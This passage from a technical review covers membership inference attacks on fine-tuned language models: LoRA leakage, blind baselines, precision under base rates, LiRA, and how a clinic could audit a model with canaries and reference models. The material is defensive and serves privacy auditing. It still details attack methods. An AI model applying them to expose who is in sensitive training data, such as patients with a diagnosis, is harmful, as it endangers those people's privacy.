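A low score for LoRA can also reflect a weak attack. Wen and colleagues found almost no leakage from LoRA on SST-2, but they used only a loss threshold and limited the training. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tried 15 attacks, many of which used the pretrained model for comparison. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned with LoRA for three passes on each dataset, the best attack had an AUC of 0.765 on AG News, 0.721 on conversations with chatbots and 0.775 on medical exam questions. After ten passes, the best AUC was close to 1.

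The AG News result is useful evidence about fairly short texts because each training example was a single news item, while the EZ-MIA tests joined several together. But the models in *LoRA-Leak* were trained on each item's text as well as its category, so the result does not show how much a classifier trained with LoRA would leak.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one usually made the attacks stronger. On the medical questions, it raised the AUC of Min-K%++ from 0.689 to 0.775. An attacker can usually make this comparison because LoRA weights work only with their original pretrained model, which the publisher of the weights normally names.

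Ran and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the leakage. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the trainable parts during each training step, worked well on AG News. The table gives the loss on unseen texts, the gap between training and test loss, and the AUC of the best attack.

| Share switched off | Loss on unseen texts | Train-test gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.099 | 0.059 | 0.764 |
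| 65% | 1.097 | 0.046 | 0.724 |
| 85% | 1.096 | 0.033 | 0.686 |
| 95% | 1.098 | 0.014 | 0.610 |
| 99% | 1.108 | −0.003 | 0.553 |

The model did about as well on unseen texts at rates up to 95%, while the gap and the AUC fell together. Protection under LoRA can therefore be increased further with little loss of performance on unseen texts. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had no clear effect.

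The train-test gap was less informative on the chatbot conversations. It was only 0.007, which suggests little risk, but the best attack still had an AUC of 0.721. The gap may have been so small because the unseen conversations were easier to predict than the training data. A model trained with strong differential privacy, which could hardly have memorised anything, had a loss 0.054 lower on the unseen conversations than on the training data.

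Differential privacy lowered the best AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54 on all three datasets, even with ε = 10. But it raised the loss on unseen AG News texts from 1.098 to 1.223. Training took 31 times as long on AG News, and 7 and 11 times as long on the other two datasets.

### Does training fewer weights reduce the risk?

Some methods train even fewer weights than LoRA. Prefix tuning learns extra inputs for the model's layers, and (IA)³ learns numbers that scale the model's internal signals. Sun and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2 using balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.5.

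| Method | Trainable weights, according to the study | PubMed RCT | Yelp reviews | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | 0.766 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| LoRA | 33.6 million | 0.672 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Prefix tuning | 5.3 million | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.663 |
| (IA)³ | 0.6 million | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that the risk falls as the number of trainable weights falls, but its count for LoRA is doubtful. The LoRA settings it describes, with rank-8 matrices in two parts of each layer, would give about 4.2 million trainable weights in this model. LoRA would then have fewer than prefix tuning but still leak more.

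The risk also depends on which weights are trained. Ran and colleagues applied LoRA to different parts of Llama-2 while keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On AG News, the best attack had an AUC of 0.765 when they trained all the main parts of each layer, but 0.585 when they trained only the down-projection matrices, which reduce the size of the vectors at the end of each layer. The loss on unseen texts rose only from 1.098 to 1.110.

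Studies disagree about how the size of the underlying model affects the risk under LoRA. In the XSum experiment, larger models were more exposed, but at a fixed rank they also had more trainable weights. Ran and colleagues held the number of trainable weights roughly constant and found the risk rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then fell. Sun and colleagues found almost the same risk for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (0.672 and 0.679).

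### Is it safer to train only the head?

The head is a model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of a text into scores for labels or tokens. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) found that training only the head was more vulnerable than the other methods tested, including full fine-tuning and small adapters, even though it leaves the rest of the model fixed.

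This result may not apply to classifiers, because their heads are much smaller than those that predict text. When GPT-2 predicts text, its head computes a score for each of about 50,000 tokens from 768 numbers, which takes about 39 million weights. A head that chooses between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" needs only about 1,500. Mireshghallah and colleagues probably studied the larger kind of head, because they also tested whether attackers could extract training text, which requires a model that predicts text.

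A small head can still memorise a small dataset. Morris and colleagues cite older work showing that a single-layer network can store up to two bits per weight. A two-label head on GPT-2 has 768 effective weights, because only the difference between the two label scores affects the decision, so it could fit roughly 1,500 arbitrary labels. Faustini and colleagues seem to have used only 259 CoLA sentences for each model, which may explain how they could overfit GPT-2 while training so few weights. The same head could not memorise all 8,551 labels in CoLA if they were arbitrary, though it might fit some of the unusual labels.

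The head was also the only part trained in most of the image classifiers that Tobaben and colleagues attacked, and the attacks succeeded when there were few examples per class.

Head-only training can also seem safe because the model has learned very little. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that head-only training on Enron emails changed the model's evaluation score on such emails only from 2.388 to 2.387, and that training on German Wikipedia changed the corresponding score from 2.732 to 2.712. The score changed more for a dataset of chat dialogues, from 2.747 to 2.454. A failed attack on the model trained on emails would be weak evidence that head-only training protects privacy, because the training had hardly changed the model's predictions.

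## When is a high attack score not evidence of memorisation?

An attack may score highly because members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training. Even when the score does reflect training, the signal may be too weak to support a claim about any particular text.

### Attacks that never query the model

Researchers who study a model that someone else trained usually cannot randomly choose which texts go into its training data. Many have instead taken members from sources the developer probably used, and non-members from later texts in the same sources. The two sets then differ in date, and often in subject, style and formatting, which researchers call distribution shift.

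In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" attacks, which use only the texts and never query a model. The blind attacks did better than the best published attacks on all eight datasets tested. The table shows four of these datasets.

| Members and non-members | False positive rate | Caught by best published attack | Caught by blind attack |
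|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2022 (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books added to Project Gutenberg before and after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers from all earlier dates and from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

A simple blind attack on WikiMIA, which checked whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023, caught 52.3% of members, and a classifier that counted words caught more. The Gutenberg set was limited to books first published between 1850 and 1910 to avoid this problem. But its members were added to the website earlier than its non-members, and links in the site's standard preface had since changed from ".htm" to ".html". When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting, their attack still caught 16.6% of members. Even a one-month gap mattered, because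 papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, made the same kind of check with a classifier based on common words. On WikiMIA, the classifier had an AUC of 0.988 for 32-token passages and 0.994 for 128-token passages. AttenMIA, the attack that seemed to work best on short passages, did no better at 32 tokens and worse at 128.

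When a blind attack is strong, we cannot tell from the published attacks' scores whether they detected any membership. The problem also affects fine-tuned models whenever the non-members come from a different source, as with the official CoLA and SST-2 validation sets, or when a researcher creates non-members by editing members.

### Attacks on matched texts

Some models come with a random split between training and test data, which removes most of these differences. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* describes five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the official split of their training collection, the Pile. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On Wikipedia text, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.579. When the researchers replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023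 onwards, that attack's AUC rose to 0.796.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports AUCs near 0.4 for Min-K% on arXiv papers and web pages, two matched parts of the Pile. The attack therefore tended to score non-members above members.

Cleaning up a random split can bring the problem back. Many held-out texts share long strings with the training data, so the Pythia tests were also run after removing non-members that shared more than 20% of their 7-grams with it. The attacks then did much better. Meeus and colleagues ran their word-counting classifier on both the lightly and the strictly filtered data. The table compares its AUC with that of a loss threshold on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

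| Source | Light filtering: loss threshold | Light filtering: word counts | Strict filtering: loss threshold | Strict filtering: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.860 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.574 | 0.539 |

On most sources, the classifier that never queried the model did almost as well as the attack. Excluding near-duplicates of training texts from the non-members is sensible, but strict filtering leaves only the non-members that least resemble the training data, and these are easy to recognise without querying the model.

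The near-chance results date from 2024 and apply to the attacks of that time, on models mostly trained on each text once or twice. *OLMo-Detect*, published in October 2026, found more leakage in a study of nine parts of the OLMo 2 training data. It matched members and non-members on wording and length, and on quality and date where possible. A blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50. The best of 18 attacks averaged only 0.68, but results varied widely between kinds of text. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that typically occurred six times in the training data, the zlib correction had an AUC of 0.99 against the 32-billion-parameter model, so attacks can detect strong leakage even when the texts are matched.

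A blind AUC of 0.50 is evidence, but not proof, that members and non-members don't differ in their text. Meeus and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated classifier might find differences that word counts miss. *OLMo-Detect* also uses members selected to match the non-members' word frequencies, so a classifier that counts words was likely to fail. This selection matters less for GSM8K, where even randomly chosen members used much the same words as the non-members.

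### How often is an accusation right?

Suppose that a fair test has established an attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). The share of flagged texts that really are members, called precision, also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If that share is π, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this to two results from earlier sections, both at a 1% false positive rate. EZ-MIA identified 39.4% of members for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on AG News, and an attack on a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA identified 1.5%.

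| Share of candidates who are members | Precision if the attack catches 39.4% | Precision if the attack catches 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 14% |
| 1% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.15% |

The first row corresponds to the coin toss in the membership game, and most studies also test attacks on an even mix of members and non-members. Real attackers may face something closer to the third row. Suppose an employer tests one line about each of 10,000 job applicants, and 100 of them are in the hospital's HIV dataset. The stronger attack would flag about 39 patients and 99 other people. A flagged applicant's chance of being a patient would rise from 1% to 28%, but the attack would also cast suspicion on the 99 people who were never in the data.

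A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the attack's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. For the weaker attack this ratio is only 1.5, so its flags are of little use unless the attacker already had good reason to suspect someone. At a 1% false positive rate the ratio cannot exceed 100, so if one candidate in a hundred is a member, only about half the flags would be correct even for an attack that caught every member.

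A stricter threshold can help. At a 0.1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 9.8% of members on AG News, which is 98 times the false positive rate. If one text in a hundred were a member, the texts it flagged would also be members about half the time. But it would find only about ten of the 100 patients.

The base rate of members does not affect whether a model leaks. A developer who inserts texts into the training data at random and identifies 39.4% of them at a 1% false positive rate has found a serious leak, even if members would be rare among the texts an outsider would test.

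### How many non-members does a test need?

These calculations assume that we know the false positive rate, but a low rate is difficult to measure. CoLA's validation set has 1,043 sentences. Even if they were fair non-members, a measured rate of 1% would mean about ten false positives, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about one. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the true rate.

| Non-members flagged | Measured rate | 95% interval |
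|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,043 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 1 of 1,043 | 0.1% | 0.002% to 0.5% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |

This uncertainty also affects precision. If an attack catches 39.4% of members and one candidate in a hundred is a member, the interval in the first row gives a precision between 18% and 46%. When an attack flags only one non-member, the actual false-positive rate could be five times the measured rate or a small fraction of it.

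A researcher needs about 100 flagged non-members to measure a false positive rate to within about a fifth of its value. That means testing 10,000 non-members for a 1% rate and 100,000 for a 0.1% rate. The main EZ-MIA tests had 10,000 non-members, which is enough to measure a 1% rate this precisely but not a 0.1% rate.

A score can also be high by chance when the test includes few members. An attack that catches 1.5% of 500 members has caught seven or eight texts, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from roughly 0.6% to 3%. A single test of that size could not distinguish the attack on the CoLA classifier from guessing, which would catch 1%.

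### LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, examined how much these problems affect one of the strongest attacks. They ran LiRA with 256 reference models on three image datasets and one dataset of shopping records, and changed four things:

- They trained the target models with stronger measures against overfitting, such as dropout and more varied image alterations. For the image datasets, they also tried starting from a pretrained model.
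- They set the attack's threshold using only the reference models. Earlier tests had used the target's own scores for known members and non-members, which an outside attacker would not have.
- They calculated precision for groups in which 10% or 1% of candidates were members, as well as for an even mix.
- They repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds to see whether the attack flagged the same records.

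The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using thresholds intended to give a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members caught | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
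| Less overfitting, pretrained model | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

Better training made the models more accurate and much harder to attack. Setting the threshold from reference models barely changed precision for the overfitted model in the first row. Most of the decline from the top of the table to the bottom therefore comes from a real reduction in leakage, and the difference between the last two columns comes from the base-rate problem.

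The choice of threshold mattered more when Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. When they based thresholds on the target's own scores, precision was 100% for every model and every base rate. But each model had only about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of a record. The threshold therefore had to be higher than every non-member's score, which guaranteed perfect precision on those records. When they used thresholds from the reference models and 1% of records were members, average precision was 95% for the original training method, 67% with less overfitting and 49% with a pretrained model. In the last case, the attack identified only about 21 of 25,000 members.

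The results also suggest that the ratio of test loss to training loss is a better warning sign than the gap between training and test accuracy. Across 41 configurations, models with higher loss ratios were consistently easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, measures against overfitting reduced the accuracy gap only from 6.3 points to 4.7, but cut the loss ratio from 71 to 1.9. Unlike accuracy, loss also reflects how confident a model is.

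Over 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 CIFAR-10 images at least once at the 0.001% setting, but only 367 of them in every run. When an image's score is near an extreme threshold, small random changes in training can move it across.

The underlying scores were more stable. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 images by how far their scores differed between models trained with and without them, the average rank correlation between two runs was 0.83. Two runs shared an average of 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images (the top 1%). About 90% of the images that made the top 1% in one run but not in another still ranked in the other run's top 6%. One run is not enough to identify exactly which records are most exposed, but an auditor could use LiRA to decide which records to inspect or protect first, taking a somewhat larger group than needed to allow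 for these shifts.

These experiments did not include language models, and the protection from pretraining may not carry over fully to them. GPT-2-XL also starts from pretrained weights, yet EZ-MIA identified almost all of the training examples after full fine-tuning on XSum.

### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack shows only that one method did not work. The near-chance results on Pythia could mean that pretrained models leak very little or that the attacks were too weak. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models for their LiRA experiments, and LiRA clearly beat guessing even after a single pass through the data. This suggests that weak attacks were at least part of the reason for the Pythia results. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%,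 so the attack was probably close to its limit by then.

The choice of attack matters just as much for fine-tuned models. At a 1% false positive rate on GPT-2 fine-tuned on AG News, the loss threshold identified about a twentieth as many members as EZ-MIA, so an auditor who used only the loss threshold might have declared the model safe.

Newer attacks can be weaker than older ones. Meeus and colleagues tested 14 attacks on the 100-token artificial sequences that had 1,000 copies in the book experiment described earlier. The older reference ratio attack had an AUC of 0.704. Two of the newer attacks had AUCs of 0.477 and 0.480, so they missed a trace that the reference ratio could detect.

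An attack can also fail because its assumptions do not suit the data. ReCaLL, one of the attacks tested in *OLMo-Detect*, puts non-member texts before the text being tested and measures how much they disrupt the model's predictions. It assumes that the disruption will be greater for members. GSM8K problems all have a similar format, so the added texts worked as examples and improved the predictions for members. ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.10 on this dataset, while the more effective attacks averaged 0.88.

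Distribution shift can hide leakage as well as create the appearance of it. When *OLMo-Detect* replaced the matched members from a collection of maths web pages with randomly chosen ones, the loss threshold's AUC rose by 0.29, but the zlib correction's fell by 0.31. An auditor who used badly matched texts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model with two simple attacks.

Small differences between the auditor's copy of a text and the training copy can also cause a miss. The Pythia researchers replaced one random token in member texts of up to 200 words. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the reference attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered members. Someone whose copy of a message contains a typo might be told that the model never trained on it, even though the model trained on the rest of it. One changed token would probably matter more in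 a ten-token sentence.

Small tests can miss leaks too. If an attack detects none of 300 members, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true detection rate is about 1.2%. At that rate, the same attack would identify about 1,200 people in a model trained on the records of 100,000 patients.

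## How should a model trained on sensitive text be audited?

In a privacy audit, a developer or an outside examiner attacks a model under controlled conditions to estimate what a real attacker could learn. Suppose a clinic wants to fine-tune a model on 10,000 one-line notes, five for each of 2,000 patients. All the patients have the same illness, so anyone who learns that a patient is in the data learns the diagnosis. The same kind of audit would work for one-line customer complaints.

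### Who is the attacker?

The auditor first decides what the attacker can query, which depends on what the clinic releases.

| What the clinic releases | What the attacker can measure | A suitable attack |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that returns label probabilities | One label loss per note | LiRA |
| A text-predicting model that returns token probabilities | A loss for every token | LiRA, or a comparison with the pretrained model |
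| The model's weights | Every loss, plus gradients and internal signals | The same attacks, with unlimited queries |
| Only synthetic notes written by the model | The wording of those notes | Train a second model on the notes and attack that |

The auditor also decides what information the attacker already has. An employer might have one line about a job applicant, while a former staff member might have all five of a patient's notes. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) give their attacker at least as much power and information as a realistic attacker would have. If a strong attacker fails, weaker ones using the same method should fail too.

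Releasing only synthetic text reduces the risk but does not remove it. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, on Enron emails mixed with artificial ones. They had it write 100,000 new emails and fine-tuned a second copy of Gemma on those. The second model gave higher probabilities to the artificial emails in the original training data than to similar ones left out, although it was trained on neither. Inferring membership from these probabilities worked much better than counting word pairs in the synthetic text, but clearly worse than attacking the first model directly.

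### Records or people

A record-level audit tests whether a particular note was in the training data, and a person-level audit tests whether any of a patient's notes were. The person-level audit matters more to the clinic's patients, because a single note is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

The choice determines how the auditor holds out data. If the auditor tossed a coin for each note, only about 62 of the 2,000 patients (one in 32) would have all five notes left out. Most held-out notes would belong to patients with other notes in the training data. The model might predict those held-out notes unusually well, making them harder to distinguish from the notes it was trained on. The auditor should therefore toss one coin per patient and include all five notes or none.

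Attacks that combine one person's texts are called user inference. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, describe them as a stronger threat than attacks on single texts. To see why, suppose that training on a note raises its score by half a standard deviation, and that the attacker adds up the scores of a patient's k notes. If every pair of notes has a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for correlated tokens becomes

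separation = 0.5√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table shows the share of member patients the attacker would catch at a 1% false positive rate if the scores are normally distributed.

| Notes per patient | Independent notes | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 46% | 9.6% |

Weak evidence adds up quickly when the notes are independent. At a correlation of 0.2, however, no number of notes can provide more evidence than five independent ones. In the ClinicalBERT study described earlier, combining each patient's passages helped much less than combining independent passages would have.

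Extra notes can weaken the attack. If four of a patient's five notes are stock phrases that leave no trace in the model, such as "Attended, no concerns", adding all five scores identifies only 1.8% of members, compared with 3.4% for the informative note alone. The same happens if the attacker has five notes but the clinic trained on only one of them. As with tokens, an attacker can avoid this by giving the informative notes more weight.

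The auditor should give each patient one combined score and set the threshold using the scores of non-member patients. The auditor should not count a patient as identified just because at least one note is flagged. With five independent notes and a 1% false positive rate for each, that rule would wrongly flag 4.9% of non-member patients and correctly flag 15.8% of members. Adding up the notes' scores would correctly flag about 30% of members at the same 4.9% false positive rate.

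### Holding patients out and training reference models

The clinic probably wants its final model to learn from all 2,000 patients, which leaves no real non-members to test it against. The auditor can instead train audit models with the same method on random halves of the patients:

1. Draw 64 random sets of 1,000 patients, and fine-tune a model on all the notes from each set. Each patient will be a member for about 32 models and a non-member for the other 32.
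2. Choose the attack and its settings using some of these models, and keep the others for the final results. As the earlier example of picking the best of 150 attacks showed, testing the winner on the same texts exaggerates its success.
3. Treat each of the remaining models in turn as the target, and use the others as reference models.
4. Combine the results for each patient to see who is exposed repeatedly and who was flagged once by chance.

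Because the notes are few and short, 64 fine-tuning runs may be feasible even for a fairly large model. Each audit model is trained on notes from half as many patients as the final model would be. More data usually lowers the risk to each example, so the audit will probably overstate the final model's risk somewhat if the number of passes over the data stays the same.

If 64 training runs are impractical, two can still be useful. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a dataset into random halves, train a model on each and use each model as the other's reference. Patterns that appear in both halves, such as medical vocabulary, raise the probabilities in both models, so their effect largely cancels out when the models are compared. Two models are enough to estimate average leakage, but not how much a particular patient's score varies from one training run to the next.

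### Reporting the results

Suppose the attack on one audit model flags 113 of 1,000 member patients and 10 of 1,000 non-members. The auditor should report a true positive rate of 11.3%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 13%, and a false positive rate of 1.0%, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. The auditor should also report the attack's precision for a realistic share of members among the patients tested.

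Confidence intervals for rates measured on individual notes need to account for notes that come from the same patient. If the attack wrongly flags 50 of 5,000 held-out notes, treating the notes as independent gives an interval of 0.7% to 1.3%. But if the 50 notes are all the notes of ten patients, that interval is too narrow, because the evidence amounts to 10 errors among 1,000 people. Bootstrapping by patient corrects for this. It repeatedly draws random sets of patients, with all their notes, and recalculates the rate each time.

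An average can hide a small group of very exposed people. Suppose the attack identifies 18 of 20 members with unusual patient notes but only about 1% of the other 980 members. The overall rate is then 2.8%, which seems fairly safe. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues (2026), in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. A disproportionate number of those patients came from under-represented groups.

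The auditor should therefore break the results down by:

- the length of the notes, using a separate threshold for each range of lengths;
- the rarity of the wording, the illness and any other details;
- the label, if the model is a classifier;
- the number of copies and near-copies, counting those from the same patient separately from those that other patients share.

Small groups give imprecise results. The 95% interval for 18 of 20 patients runs from 68% to 99%, and 20 non-members are far too few to measure a 1% false positive rate. The 64 audit models help because they give each patient about 32 scores as a non-member, although scores for the same patient are related. An auditor who examines dozens of groups will also find some that look exposed by chance, so surprising results need checking on models that were not used to find them.

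### Canaries

A canary is an artificial record that the auditor adds to the training data to measure its effect on the model. The auditor writes a set of canaries, inserts a random half and compares the model's scores for the two halves. The auditor can use this method on the final model even when it has trained on every real patient. Repeating a canary can also show the effect of repeated information without further exposing a real patient.

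For the clinic, the auditor could write five notes for each of 200 invented patients, matching the length, abbreviations and mix of labels in the real notes. Half of the invented patients might have routine notes and half might have notes with rare details, such as an allergy to parrots. The auditor then tosses a coin for each invented patient to decide whether all five notes or none go into the training data. These invented notes, the canaries, must go through the same steps as real notes, including any removal of duplicates.

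About 500 canary notes would make up nearly 5% of the training data, which could affect the model. About 100 excluded patients would still be too few to measure a 1% false positive rate accurately. This test could reveal a serious leak in the final model, while the audit models would provide more precise figures. Mitchell and colleagues inserted 3,000 canaries and held out another 3,000. With ten copies of each, the inserted canaries replaced 6.4% of their much larger training set.

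They produced realistic canaries by asking the instruction-following version of the pretrained model to write plausible company emails. They raised the temperature T, which makes unlikely words more common. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's score for that token. The method uses no private text, and an auditor could adapt it to clinical notes by changing the instructions.

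The best temperature for writing canaries depended on the training method. In a one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on ten copies of each canary, rank-4 LoRA best memorised the most ordinary canaries, which were written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. The best temperature was 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the attack perfectly identified canaries written at temperatures above 1, as well as sequences of random tokens.

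### How unnatural canaries mislead

An audit that relies on random-token canaries can underestimate how much a model memorised, because the model may fail to learn random tokens while memorising other text. In the 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, Mitchell and colleagues found random-token canaries harder to detect than the high-temperature canaries unless each had 30 copies.

They can also exaggerate the risk, as in the PersonaChat experiment, where random tokens were far easier to detect than ordinary conversations.

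Panda and colleagues tested several canary designs, each an ordinary piece of text followed by one secret token. The secret was a random token, a token that rarely follows the one before it, or a new token added to the vocabulary and used nowhere else. They attacked the models with a loss threshold. The table shows the share of members the attack identified at a 1% false positive rate. In the first three columns of results, the training loss covered only the secret, and in the last it covered the whole text.

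| Model | Random token | Rare pair | New token | New token, loss on whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 4.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 19.2% | 49.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 44.2% | 52.4% | 28.2% | 0.8% |

Changing the secret from a random token to a new one raised detection from 4.2% to 49.6% for Qwen2.5 but lowered it for Llama 3.2. Training on the whole text greatly reduced detection in all three models, so canaries need to be trained with the same loss function as the real notes. In a classifier, a random label on a realistic note will often be hard to predict, so such a canary measures the exposure of mislabelled notes rather than typical ones.

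Testing with tokens invented for the audit can help find the worst case, but the detection rate is not an estimate for real patients, whose notes contain no such tokens. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), another study that uses canaries, warns that its measurements "should not be interpreted as privacy guarantees for natural training records". The clinic should therefore report separate results for routine-looking canaries, unusual canaries and real notes.

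Odd canaries are less useful for an audit when the clinic releases only synthetic notes. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues found that the canaries best suited to attacking a model directly were not the best for auditing its synthetic text. A model may memorise a bizarre sentence but be unlikely to produce anything like it when asked for a typical note. They recommend canaries with an ordinary opening, which makes related text more likely to appear in the output, and an unusual ending, which makes the canary's influence easier to recognise.

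### Models that are already trained

An auditor can't add canaries to a finished model without retraining it. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use random strings that already occur in training data, such as shortened web addresses and cryptographic hashes (strings computed from a file). The auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to serve as non-members. This avoids the differences in date and subject between members and non-members that spoil many tests.

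One-line clinical notes rarely contain randomly generated strings. Complaint records might, if each has a random reference code. An audit that used these codes would measure how well the model memorised them, which could differ from how well it memorised the complaints.

A fine-tuned model can also leak its pretraining data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite work that extracted training text, including contact details, from a commercial chat model using only prompts. Attacks that compare a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version are poorly suited to finding such leaks, because both models were trained on the text. If the clinic starts from a model that another hospital trained on its own patients' notes, an audit that finds no leaks of the clinic's notes is no evidence that the other hospital's patients are safe.

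### Evidence from medical text

Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, tested membership inference on short medical texts. Savine used LoRA to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for three passes over about 3,000 descriptions of harmful drug reactions, and held out another 1,000 as non-members. The descriptions averaged 36 tokens, or about 25 words, and came from published case reports and other medical literature. The attack was the reference ratio, with the pretrained model as the reference.

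The AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.83, depending on which parts of the model Savine trained. Each attention layer in a transformer uses query and key matrices to weight earlier tokens, and value and output matrices to pass on their content. With 262,144 trainable weights in each case, about 0.004% of the model, the AUC was 0.68 for the query matrices and 0.80 for the value matrices, so training very few weights did not prevent leakage.

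If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, AUCs of 0.68 and 0.83 would mean catching about 5% and 16% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The true figures could be much lower, as they were for EZ-MIA on the Enron emails. On the other hand, Llama 2 may have seen some of the medical literature in pretraining, which would have weakened the attack.

Savine also repeated one description 16 times in the training data and prompted the model with the first half, about two patients with a dangerous reaction. At a low temperature, the model reproduced the rest exactly, including the names of three drugs. At higher temperatures, the wording changed but the output still named one of the drugs, metoclopramide. An auditor who counted only exact matches would have missed these outputs. Before treating the drug's name as a leak, the auditor would need to give the same prompt to a model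 not trained on that description, which might also produce the name from general medical knowledge.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether models link a patient to a diagnosis. They took real case reports, gave each an invented patient identifier and fine-tuned models to name the diagnosis from the report and the identifier. They then asked for the diagnosis using the identifier alone. A model that had only learned medicine could only guess, so consistently correct answers would show that it had memorised individual patients' diagnoses.

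Across this dataset and two others, one of student essays and one of invented job applications, memorisation kept rising after the loss on unseen data reached its minimum. It levelled off only after about ten times as many passes. Stopping at the minimum prevented much of the memorisation but worked least well for rare, unpredictable details. The developer chooses the stopping point using average loss, which a few exposed details barely affect. A clinic that stops training early should therefore still check its most unusual notes.

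The researchers' own defence, TRAP, penalises the model whenever it gives a token a much higher probability than a reference model trained on the other half of the data. It reduced memorisation to nearly the level of a model that had not been fine-tuned, with little loss of performance. The clinic would have to keep all of a patient's notes in the same half. Otherwise, the reference model would also be trained on some of that patient's notes, and the penalty would miss some of what the main model had memorised.

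These experiments used published reports and invented identifiers. Real clinic notes may be more repetitive, and five notes about one patient may share details that no published case contains. The clinic therefore can't use either study's figures in place of its own audit.

### Differentially private training

TRAP has no formal guarantee covering every possible attack. Differentially private training does, because it limits each record's effect on the model and hides what remains with random noise. The standard method works as follows:

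1. Draw a random batch, usually by including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. Calculate a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every component.
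5. Divide the result by the batch size, and use it to update the weights.
6. Repeat, keeping account of the total privacy loss. An accounting formula turns q, σ and the number of updates into ε for a chosen δ, and training must stop before ε exceeds the agreed limit.

Clipping most affects records with large gradients, which are often those to which the model assigns low probability. But clipping alone does not guarantee privacy, because without noise an attacker might still detect a record's clipped contribution.

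Applied to the guess "member", the guarantee gives the limit on the true positive rate described earlier. Applied to the guess "non-member", it gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

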